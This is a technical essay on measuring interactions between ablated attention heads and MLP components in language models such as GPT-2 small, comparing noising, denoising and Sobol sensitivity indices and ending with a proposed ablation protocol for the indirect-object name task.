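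The formula suggests that similar prompts should produce small interactions. This fits the rank correlations between noising and denoising reported earlier for GPT-2 small, which were 0.996 on subject–verb agreement and 0.509 on the name task with unrelated names. In larger models the correlation can be close to zero. It was 0.15 in GPT-2 medium on the same name task and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on a task about completing a later year.

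Most of these comparisons change the task along with the distance between prompts. The cleanest one keeps both the task and the model fixed. For the name task in GPT-2 small, exchanging the two names instead of using three new ones raises the correlation to 0.919. The gender-bias result fits this pattern less well. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use their formula to explain why Vig and co-authors (2020), whose prompts differed by one pronoun, could assume no interaction. Yet on a gender-bias task that they credit to the same study, the correlation in GPT-2 small is only 0.603. Rank correlation is a poor measure of how much of the total effect is interaction, because it gives every head equal weight. Most heads hardly affect the answer, so tiny interactions can change their order.

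Benchmarks for methods that search for circuits (sets of components that together perform a task) may make interactions look like less of a problem than they are. Some of these benchmarks use Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the correct circuit is known in advance. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 such programs and found no interaction in 99 of them. Tracr stores each variable of the program in separate directions, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so effects usually add. A search method that scores one component at a time can therefore do well on such a benchmark and still fail on a trained network.

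### Which heads does each direction miss?

The name task is the best place to check the two directions against independent evidence. Kevin Wang and co-authors (2023) found a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, partly by ablating whole groups, and described what each group does. In "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", several groups of early heads detect that "Mary" occurs twice. Four inhibition heads use this to reduce the later heads' attention to "Mary", and name movers copy "John" to the output. Two negative name movers push the output towards the wrong name.

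In the following table, L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9. Each effect is how much the head's clean output raises the logit difference, averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts.

| Head | Role | Denoising | Noising | Rank out of 144, denoising / noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | 1 / 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | 2 / 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | 0.113 | 4 / 20 |
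| L9H0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 | −0.024 | 12 / 128 |
| L8H6 | Inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | 133 / 1 |
| L5H5 | Detects repetition | 0.020 | 1.082 | 19 / 2 |
| L3H0 | Detects repetition | 0.000 | 0.544 | 63 / 5 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | 144 / 144 |

Noising makes L9H6 look harmful, although it is the second most useful head under denoising. Denoising misses the most important inhibition head and nearly all the heads that detect repetition, because the rest of the network runs on the second prompt, which contains three different names. Since no name is repeated in that prompt, restoring the output of a single detecting head achieves nothing.

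Averaging the two columns gives the coefficient of each head's ANOVA main effect at q = 0.5, treating the rest of the network as a single switch. L9H9 has the largest average among the helpful heads (1.43), and L8H6 (0.60) and L5H5 (0.55) also rank high. Most backup name movers still have small averages, such as 0.03 for L9H0. The average therefore avoids the worst errors of using either direction alone, but it is not enough on its own to identify which heads' effects are due to interaction.

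The denoising effect also varies a lot between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, its standard deviation across prompts is larger than its mean. The confidence intervals in the paper are narrow only because there are 1,000 pairs.

### Ablating the circuit and everything else

Vaidvanathan and colleagues then treated the circuit as one component and the other 118 heads as another, and replaced each component's outputs with its outputs on the second prompt.

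| Heads ablated | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Ablating every head does less damage than ablating the circuit alone, and this was true for 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The other heads raise the logit difference while the circuit is intact, but once it is ablated they shift the output towards the wrong name, so removing them as well raises the logit difference by about 1.08. If the two effects added, ablating all the heads would lower the logit difference by 6.19. The actual drop is about 2.5 smaller, and this difference is the anchored interaction.

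The paper does not calculate shares of variance, but the two-component formulas from the previous section turn its mean values into rough ones. Let z1 = 1 when the circuit is off and z2 = 1 when the other heads are off. Then b1 = −4.75, b2 = −1.44 and c = 2.52, the published estimate of the interaction. At q = 0.5 the three variances are:

- circuit: (−4.75 + 1.26)² × ¼ = 3.05
- other heads: (−1.44 + 1.26)² × ¼ = 0.008
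- interaction: 2.52² × 1/16 = 0.40

Repeating the calculation for other values of q gives the following shares.

| q | Circuit | Other heads | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 6% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 88.3% | 0.2% | 11.5% |
| 0.9 | 83% | 9% | 8% |

The main effect of the circuit dominates throughout, as engineers who work with simulators would expect. But at q = 0.5 the other 118 heads behave like x3 in the running example. Their first-order index is almost zero because they help in half of the runs and hurt in the other half. Their total-effect index is nearly 12 per cent, so a researcher who dropped them because of their first-order index would miss the whole interaction.

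These shares come from averages over prompts, which can hide interactions that differ between prompts. The published confidence interval of ±0.08 on the interaction implies a standard deviation across pairs of about 1.3. The mean of c² is therefore about 8.0 instead of 6.35, and roughly a fifth of the interaction variance is specific to the prompt. The calculation also treats each group as a single switch, so it does not estimate how the variance would divide if each of the 144 heads had its own switch.

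### Interactions within the circuit

Large interactions inside the circuit partly cancel. Pairwise measurements show that the heads are not nearly additive, yet the noising effects of the 26 individual heads add up to 5.66, not far from the 4.75 that the circuit loses when all of them are ablated together (assuming the single-head runs patched the same positions).

For all 36 pairs of an inhibition head and a head that detects repetition, ablating both does less damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. The shortfalls range from 0.004 to 0.503 and total 3.49. This is as expected if the heads form a chain, because once the inhibition head is off, the information it would have received matters less. For the eight pairs of an inhibition head and a negative name mover, ablating both does more damage than the sum, by 2.62 in total, which offsets about three quarters of the shortfall.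 For example, ablating the negative name mover L10H7 normally helps the network by 1.25, but by only 0.62 when the inhibition head L8H6 is already off.

Large anchored interactions can contribute little variance when few heads are off. If each of the 26 heads were off with probability 0.1, each pair would contribute about 0.0081 times its squared interaction to the variance, and each head about 0.09 times its squared effect. By this rough estimate, the 44 measured pairs together contribute about 2 per cent as much variance as the 26 heads do separately. The estimate excludes the other 281 pairs and all higher-order terms.

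On prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small should prefer endings above 32. Replacing the second MLP layer's output with its average over prompts whose first year ends in 01 lowers the score by 0.374, and doing the same to the third layer lowers it by 0.517. Replacing both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops, so each layer partly compensates for the loss of the other. This interaction makes up 20 per cent of the joint drop. In a Sobol analysis where each layer is independently replaced with probability q = 0.5, however, it accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variance. The interaction is similar, at 0.194, when each layer's output is replaced with its output from a matching prompt instead of the average.

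### Do backup heads really take over?

Wang and co-authors ablated the name movers as a group, then chose eight heads that noticeably affected the answer and labeled them backup name movers. They described the number eight as arbitrary. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested whether each head's effect grows when the three name movers are ablated.

| Backup head | Effect with name movers on | Growth when they are off |
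|---|---|---|
| L11H2 | −0.36 | +0.60 |
| L10H2 | +0.05 | +0.26 |
| L10H6 | +0.18 | +0.10 |
| L11H9 | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| L9H7 | +0.34 | +0.03 |
| L10H1 | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| L9H0 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| L10H10 | +0.11 | −0.02 |

Only some of these heads behave like backups. L10H2 becomes about six times as important, and L11H2 switches from hurting the answer to helping it. L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 hardly respond, even though they copy names much as the name movers do. These three also have smaller effects under noising than under denoising, which suggests redundancy. This difference must come from interactions with other parts of the network, since the name movers barely change the three heads' effects.

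The choice of replacement outputs may explain part of the disagreement with the original labels. Wang and co-authors used an average over many prompts, while Vaidvanathan and colleagues used outputs from one matching prompt. The measurements also cover one backup head at a time. The larger group effect that Gong and colleagues found came from ablating the name movers together with all eight backups, so it can include interactions among the backups.

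### What does the swap index measure?

Guo and colleagues' method is the closest in form to a Sobol analysis. They measured how the score changed when they replaced a component's output with its output on another prompt, and how it changed when they set the output to zero. They applied Jansen's formula to each set of changes, then subtracted the zeroing index from the swap index. They divided GPT-2 small into 24 groups, with the attention heads of each of its 12 layers as one group and the layer's MLP as another. They intervened at the last position of the prompt and used 500 pairs of prompts per task.

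Guo and colleagues took the other prompt from the ten most similar to the first in intact score and in how much each layer contributes directly to the answer. This keeps the inserted output close to what the network normally produces.

On factual recall, the first-layer MLP ranked first by the swap index but only ninth by zeroing. Two other established methods ranked it lower still. It was 11th by a method that counts only a group's direct contribution to the answer's logit, and 13th by AtP*, a fast gradient-based approximation to patching. The difference between the swap and zeroing indices was 0.103 and their ratio was 2.31, which implies indices of about 0.18 and 0.08. The ranking was the same across three random seeds. In a second model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the first layer's attention heads ranked highest instead of its MLP.

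Guo and colleagues conclude that this MLP carries content, so wrong content does more harm than no content. The ratio is less surprising than it looks. Suppose a component adds h to the score, where h has mean μ and variance v across prompts, and the inserted value is an independent draw from the same distribution. Swapping gives an index of v / Var(Y), and zeroing gives (v + μ²) / (2Var(Y)). If μ is zero, the swap index is exactly twice the zeroing index, even with no interaction anywhere in the network. Similarly, in their own theory, the difference between swapping and zeroing is positive when the part of a component's output that varies between prompts affects the score more than the constant part does. This difference is useful for distinguishing components, but it does not measure interaction.

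Even a true total-effect index includes the main effect, so isolating interactions would also require the first-order index, which Guo and colleagues do not estimate. The zeroing index is not a share of variance, and the swap index approximates one only if the matched prompts come close to a true redraw of one component with the others fixed. Both can therefore exceed 1, and three of 72 indices (24 groups on three tasks) did, all of them in the first layer. One was for the first-layer MLP, which ranks highest on factual recall but fails this validity check on a task that involves repeating a sequence.

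One of their follow-up experiments gives better evidence of interaction than the index does. They swapped the output of the first-layer MLP while holding the outputs of the late layers at their original values. Holding the late layers fixed removed 82 per cent of the mean squared change, so a typical change was 42 per cent as large as before. The first-layer MLP therefore has much less effect when the late layers cannot respond to it. If holding the late layers fixed is treated as the second switch, this is an anchored interaction between an early component and a group of later ones.

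### Can separate effects predict joint ablations?

Shah and colleagues supplied the broadest evidence for additivity. They used linear models to predict GPT-2's scores with 1 to 5 per cent of its components switched off, and the predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.83 to 0.89. Such tests rarely include the combinations that matter for backups. With 2.5 per cent of components off, a given pair is off together in one run out of 1,600, and a given trio in one out of 64,000. A linear model can therefore predict nearly all of those runs well and still be badly wrong about a trio of name movers or an entire circuit. In GPT-2 small, for example, adding the damage from switching off the circuit to the damage from switching off the remaining heads overestimates the damage from switching off all 144 heads by 68 per cent.

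Choosing a set of heads may be easier than predicting its joint effect. In the published rankings for the name task, the 26 heads with the largest noising effects include 19 of the circuit's 26 heads. The top 26 by denoising effect include only 14, but four of these are missing from the noising list, so the two lists together contain 23 of the circuit's heads. The other three harm the answer and are therefore at or near the bottom of both rankings, where a researcher who looked at both ends would notice them. Two sets of single-head measurements, which take little compute, would therefore have pointed to the whole circuit, along with a number of heads outside it, but would not have shown which heads form a chain and which replace each other.

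Guo and colleagues directly tested selection on factual recall by keeping only two of the 24 groups and setting the other 22 to zero. The two groups with the highest swap indices, the first-layer MLP and the attention heads of a late layer, preserved 70.0 per cent top-1 accuracy and 78.5 per cent of the logit difference. The two that ranked highest under zeroing preserved 57.4 per cent accuracy and 26.4 per cent of the logit difference. Swapping chose the better pair, even though the test itself used zeroing. But both methods score each group separately, and neither result shows how well the best pair would perform. There are only 276 possible pairs, so all of them could be tested.

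The 144 separate heads form 10,296 pairs, and testing each pair on 1,000 prompts would take more than ten million runs. Researchers who measure interactions at that scale mostly use sparse-recovery methods, such as the one by Butler and colleagues, which assume that only a few interactions are large.

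## Which practices carry over to ablating model components, and which do not?

GPT-2 small is fast enough to run ten million times, which would be out of the question for a climate model. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) intervened on 1,000 random sets of its attention heads, with 160 short prompts for each set, in 10.25 minutes on one graphics card. At that speed, intervening on all 10,296 pairs of heads with 1,000 prompts for each pair, about ten million runs, would take about 11 hours. A researcher can therefore run most of the designs that engineers use, and has to choose the ones that suit the question.

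### A budget for 144 heads

Call each choice of which components are off a setting. The times below assume the same speed and 160 prompts per setting.

| Plan | Settings | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Each head alone, from the intact network | 144 | 1.5 minutes |
| Every pair, from the intact network | 10,296 | 1.8 hours |
| Every triple, from the intact network | 487,344 | 3.5 days |
| Sobol design, 24 layer-level groups, N = 1,000 | 26,000 | 4.4 hours |
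| Sobol design, 144 heads, N = 1,000 | 146,000 | 25 hours |
| The same with pair indices | 290,000 | 50 hours |

Ablating every pair of heads from the intact network gives all the anchored pair interactions for those prompts. These interactions have no sampling error from the choice of settings and do not depend on q, but they apply only when all the other heads are working. If three heads all back each other up, this can be detected only by ablating all three together.

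A Sobol design measures effects averaged over networks with other heads missing. Each total-effect index covers interactions of every order, so in principle it can detect the three backups without a search through triples. How well this works in practice depends on q, because the effect of one backup shows up only in rows where the other two are off and the redraw changes that backup's switch. That happens in about 125 of 1,000 rows at q = 0.5, but in fewer than two at q = 0.1. Pair indices are also affected. At q = 0.1, only about 32 of 1,000 rows change both switches of a given pair, so the 50-hour design would estimate most pairs poorly.

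The indices of the 24 groups (each layer's attention heads form one group and its MLP another) show which layers matter but not which heads. Guo and colleagues started with these groups when studying factual recall, then split the attention of the last three layers into single heads. Earlier research had already linked the top-ranked head, L9H8, to retrieving facts.

### What networks offer that most simulators lack

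A graphics card can process many prompts and settings in one batch, which is why the times above are hours instead of decades. Researchers can also save and reuse a network's internal states. Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, switched off random heads in a single layer to find confident answers that depend on only a few heads. They computed the layers below it once and reran only the rest. With a layer 60 per cent of the way up, 40 masked runs took about as much computation as 17 full ones. In a design that changes one head at a time, reusing saved states this way means recomputing only about 54 per cent of GPT-2 small's layers on average.

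Access to internal states also lets a researcher split one ablation into several narrower ones, with a precision few simulators allow. Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, studied rows of weights that each produce one coordinate of an MLP layer's output. In GENERator, a language model for DNA, removing one such row raised the loss from 6.385 to 8.754. Removing its contribution only at the first position of the sequence raised the loss to 8.722, while removing it everywhere else left the loss at 6.386. A few extra runs thus showed that nearly all of the row's effect on the loss came from the first position.

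Computing gradients takes one backward pass instead of many runs of the model. Yan and colleagues used gradients to search for the set of heads with the largest joint effect on gender bias in GPT-2 small. The search took 2.6 minutes. A greedy search, which adds the best remaining head at each step, took 68 minutes and found sets with almost the same effect (0.116 compared with 0.115 for a fifth of the heads). But a gradient describes only small changes, so its predictions for full ablations need checking. In one test in *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026), gradients predicted held-out interventions with an R² of 0.818. Multiplying all the predictions by one fitted constant raised this to 0.960.

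Exact repeatability is less distinctive of ablation, since many simulators are deterministic too, but it still helps in checking surprising results. When Tzanakakis and colleagues found two ablations that nearly cancelled, they suspected a bug that failed to restore the weights, rewrote the code independently, and reproduced every value exactly. If the prompts are fixed, a surrogate's error on new settings comes entirely from missing terms or badly estimated coefficients, not measurement noise.

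### Practices that carry over

**Estimating total effects before searching for pairs** carries over because the indices require only independent inputs, which random switches provide. Smoothness and low-order dominance play no part. Two-valued inputs even make the estimates cheaper. The usual design redraws a switch, and at q = 0.1 the redraw returns the old value 82 per cent of the time, which wastes the run. A researcher can flip the switch every time instead and correct for q afterwards. Let Δ_i be the score with head i off minus the score with it on, while the other switches stay at a random setting. If Δ_i has mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i across settings, then

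- S_i = q(1 − q) μ_i² / Var(Y)
- T_i = q(1 − q) (μ_i² + σ_i²) / Var(Y)

The changes Δ_i from flipping one switch at a time are Morris's elementary effects, so for switches his screening method and a Sobol analysis are the same experiment. Flipping each head once from each of 100 random settings requires 14,500 settings in total, or about 2.5 hours. If Δ_i is roughly normal, the standard error of T_i is at most about 14 per cent of its value, not counting the error in estimating Var(Y).

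**Using the gap between T_i and S_i to choose where to look** also carries over. The gap is q(1 − q)σ_i² / Var(Y), so it is large when the effect of a head depends on which others are off. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found such a case in the negative name mover L10H7. Ablating it normally raises the logit difference by 1.25, but lowers it by 0.27 when the three name movers are off.

The gap also limits how much variance a search can miss in any one pair. A pair's variance counts towards the gaps of both its heads, so it cannot exceed the smaller gap. If a head's gap is 0.5 per cent, no pair that includes it accounts for more than 0.5 per cent of the variance. A large gap does not identify which other heads are involved. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) tried a rule for choosing informative ablations in small synthetic networks and found it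 no more efficient than random choice. He did not select by gap, but his result is a reason to test some random pairs as well.

**Stating the input distribution** matters more in ablation than in engineering, because the researcher invents the distribution, including the replacement. When the second prompt contains three unrelated names, L5H5 has the second-largest noising effect of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. When it contains the same two names swapped, Vaidvanathan and colleagues report that L5H5 and the other three heads of its type drop out of the top 26. Two careful researchers could therefore publish different circuits for the same task. A paper should state q, the replacement, the score and how the prompts were sampled.

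**Confidence intervals and convergence checks** carry over, but there are two sources of sampling error instead of one. The researcher should resample the settings to see how much the indices depend on which heads happened to be off, and resample the prompts to see whether the result would hold for other sentences. Guo and colleagues drew 1,000 bootstrap samples of their prompt pairs and also computed how often one component's index exceeded another's. Bootstrapping can't reveal an event absent from the data, so if two backup heads were never off together, the intervals for their indices will be narrow but wrong.

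Tomaszewski's experiment is an example of a convergence check for pairs. He raised the number of pair ablations from 4 to 56 and predicted the effects of ablations he had not yet run. Across 30 networks, the average error fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148. His method recovered redundant components, but even with the extra data it did not reliably recover components that work only in combination.

**Validating a fitted surrogate on held-out random ablations** has the strongest direct support. Tzanakakis and colleagues chose ten rows of weights in DNABERT-2, another DNA model, and tested several surrogates on 20 held-out joint interventions that halved rows and 20 that removed them completely. For halving, adding up the separately measured effects gave an R² of −0.02, slightly worse than always predicting the average. A fitted additive model reached 0.52, and adding all 45 pair terms raised this to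 0.89. For complete removal, the additive model reached 0.58 and the pair model 0.79. Twenty tests is a small sample, but it was enough to show that adding up the separate effects predicted joint halving poorly, which the single ablations had not revealed.

### Screening carries over with conditions

Group screening saves runs by switching several components together, but it fails when their effects cancel. Tzanakakis and colleagues found an extreme case in one layer of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small language model.

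| Rows removed | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| Row 161 | 287.2% |
| Row 749 | 2.2% |
| Both | 2.1% |

An analyst who tested the two rows as a group would see the loss rise by 2.1 per cent and would discard a row whose removal alone nearly quadruples it. The engineers' precaution of arranging every input so that "high" raises the output does not help here, because removing either row alone already raises the loss and the interaction between them cancels most of the damage when both are removed.

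The remedy is to give each component in the group its own switch, then redraw all the group's switches together while the rest of the network stays at its setting. Jansen's formula then gives the group's total-effect index. For the same number of runs, the increase in loss for these two rows has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point with one shared switch at q = 0.5, and 124 percentage points with separate switches. The group's index includes every term that contains any of its members, so it is at least as large as each member's total-effect index. At the value of q used, a researcher can safely drop a group whose index is close to zero.

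Screening by single ablation misses components that matter only jointly. In DNABERT-2, removing one row raised the loss by 0.022 and removing another raised it by 0.006, but removing both raised it by 2.04, or 72 times the sum of the separate increases. A threshold on single effects low enough to keep both rows would discard few others.

Single ablations can still be good at finding components that matter. In the gender-bias experiment, Yan and colleagues ranked attention heads by their single effects and compared the top heads with a set chosen by greedy search. When each method selected a tenth of GPT-2 small's heads, the top-ranked heads had 97 per cent of the greedy set's joint effect. The ranking did much worse on individual MLP neurons, where its best score with up to 15 per cent of the neurons was 141, compared with 8,655 for the gradient search. Part of that difference arises because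 the score is based on a ratio of probabilities, so effects that add in the logits multiply in the score. The difference is still large on a log scale, where the figures are about 5.0 and 9.1.

A researcher should therefore use single ablations from the intact network to add components to a shortlist, but never to remove them. Flips at random settings are a better basis for removal, but they can still miss a head that has backups. With q = 0.05 and 100 settings, the chance of missing a head that matters only when its one backup is off is 0.6 per cent. If the head has two backups and matters only when both are off, the chance is 78 per cent. Deliberately switching off the most important heads and measuring the remaining ones again reduces this risk and takes little compute. Wang and co-authors found the backup name movers in GPT-2 small this way.

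### Low-order dominance needs new evidence

In many simulators, inputs vary only over narrow ranges, which favours low-order terms. Ablation has no counterpart to these narrow ranges, and the size of a change can matter a great deal. For the DNABERT-2 pair, halving the two rows instead of removing them reduced their interaction from 2.01 to 0.053, a factor of 38. If the curvature of the loss were constant, the factor would have been four. Measuring the pair with small perturbations would therefore have given almost no indication of what happens at full ablation.

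Redundancy is the other reason for doubt, since a well-designed physical experiment rarely contains spare copies of an important factor.

Low-order terms can still dominate in some networks. Erramilli studied how interventions change the tendency of Qwen-2.5-7B to refuse requests. An additive model with a fitted correction predicted the effects of held-out interventions with an R² of 0.983, and adding pair terms brought no detectable improvement. On GPT-2 small's name task, by contrast, he needed an interaction term between the name movers and the negative name movers. He recommends starting with an additive model and adding pairs only if they reduce the error on new interventions, which seems the right default. Whether low-order terms dominate then has to be tested for each task, score and value of q, and the test takes a few hundred extra settings.

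### Smooth emulators do not carry over

A Gaussian process emulator predicts a new run from nearby ones. With 144 switches and q = 0.1, two random settings differ in about 26 switches, so few runs have close neighbours. The switches also have no values between on and off for the emulator to interpolate. The emulator would therefore tend to hide interactions, as it does when a simulator has too few runs.

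A polynomial in the switches suits the problem better. It has one term for each head and one for each selected pair, and it doesn't assume smoothness. With every pair included, it has 10,441 coefficients, so fitting it to a few thousand settings requires assuming that most of them are close to zero. Held-out settings can test that assumption too.

Researchers can make the switches continuous by mixing a component's own output with its replacement. Yan and colleagues do this during their gradient search, with a penalty that pushes each mixing weight to 0 or 1 by the end. An emulator fitted to such mixtures could be smooth and accurate on them but still predict full ablation poorly, so researchers should validate it with the switches fully on or off.

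### Settings from recent experiments

In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) looked for attention heads that support particular skills, such as arithmetic or working with dates, in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. His main screen zeroed one head at a time and compared the damage to the target skill with the largest damage to any other skill. As a check, he zeroed 32 random heads in each of 256 runs and fitted a linear model with 20 nonzero coefficients per skill. He then repeated the check, zeroing only eight heads in each of 1,024 runs, to reduce the general damage from zeroing many heads at once.

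The last column of the table gives the expected number of runs in which both heads of a given pair are off. The figures for Quirke are based on his Llama model, which has 1,024 heads.

| Experiment | Heads off per run | Runs | Runs with a given pair off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quirke, first check | 32 of 1,024 | 256 | 0.24 |
| Quirke, second check | 8 of 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.05 |
| Kim and colleagues, one layer | 15% | 40 | 0.9 |
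| Yan and colleagues, random sets | 14 of 144 | 1,000 | 8.8 |

Each head is ablated in about eight runs in both of Quirke's checks. That is enough to notice a dominant head, and the checks recovered the most important head for arithmetic in the Qwen model and for digits in Llama. They did not recover all the groups of five heads that his main screen selected. They were also unlikely to find interactions, since most pairs of heads were never ablated together. To measure interactions, Quirke tested all 31 non-empty combinations of each selected group of five, which gives every anchored interaction among them. This works well for a shortlist, but the number of combinations doubles with every added head.

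### A protocol for the name task

Suppose a researcher wants to know which attention heads GPT-2 small uses to finish "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", and how much those heads depend on each other. The following plan uses 160 prompts from several templates.

1. **Fix the score and the switches.** The score is the logit difference between the two names, minus its value in the intact network for the same prompt. An ablated head gets its output from the same sentence with three unrelated names. All replacements for a prompt come from the same second sentence, so that they do not contradict each other. Because the aim is to explain the intact network, q is low, at 0.05, which leaves about seven heads off in a typical setting. The researcher saves the score of every prompt separately and squares the effects before averaging over prompts, so that interactions of opposite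 sign cannot cancel.

2. **Screen the layers.** Draw 200 random settings. For each layer in turn, redraw its 12 switches separately and keep the other layers fixed. Drop a layer from the next step only if the upper end of its confidence interval is below 1 per cent of the variance. The heads in dropped layers continue to switch on and off at random, so the remaining estimates stay unbiased. Suppose that eight layers, with 96 heads, remain.

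3. **Estimate the totals.** In 100 of those settings, flip each of the 96 heads and compute S_i and T_i. Bootstrap the settings and the prompts. If the order of the top 15 heads by T_i − S_i is still changing, add settings.

4. **Test selected pairs.** Take all 105 pairs among those 15 heads and add 45 random pairs from the rest. Flip both heads of each pair in the same 100 settings. The flips from step 3 supply the single effects, so each pair needs only one new run per setting. Then ablate every head and every selected pair from the intact network to get the anchored interactions, and repeat the single ablations with the three strongest heads off to look for backups. If the random pairs interact as strongly as the selected ones, the shortlist is too short.

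5. **Validate.** Write the predicted score as the average score, plus μ_i(z_i − q) for each head, plus c_ij(z_i − q)(z_j − q) for each tested pair, where c_ij is the pair's average interaction. Compare the predictions with 1,000 new random settings at q = 0.05 and another 1,000 at q = 0.2.

| Step | New settings |
|---|---|
| Screen 12 layers | 2,600 |
| Total effects of 96 heads | 9,600 |
| 150 pairs at random settings | 15,000 |
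| Single heads and pairs from the intact network | 295 |
| Single heads with the three strongest off | 142 |
| Validation | 2,000 |

The total is about 29,600 settings, a tenth of the number in the full design with pair indices. Running them takes about five hours at the speed assumed earlier.

The researcher should report the share of variance that the main effects explain on the new settings, the share that the tested pairs add, and the share that remains unexplained. These might be 80, 8 and 12 per cent. The 12 per cent would include untested pairs, interactions among three or more heads, and errors in the coefficients. With 100 settings, errors in the main effects add about one hundredth of the sum of the gaps T_i − S_i, which is half a percentage point if the gaps sum to 0.5. Nearly all of the 12 per cent would then be interactions that the pair tests missed or measured badly. If the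 unexplained share is much larger at q = 0.2, where about 29 heads are off, the surrogate describes the network only near its intact state, and the researcher should not use it to predict the effect of removing a whole circuit.
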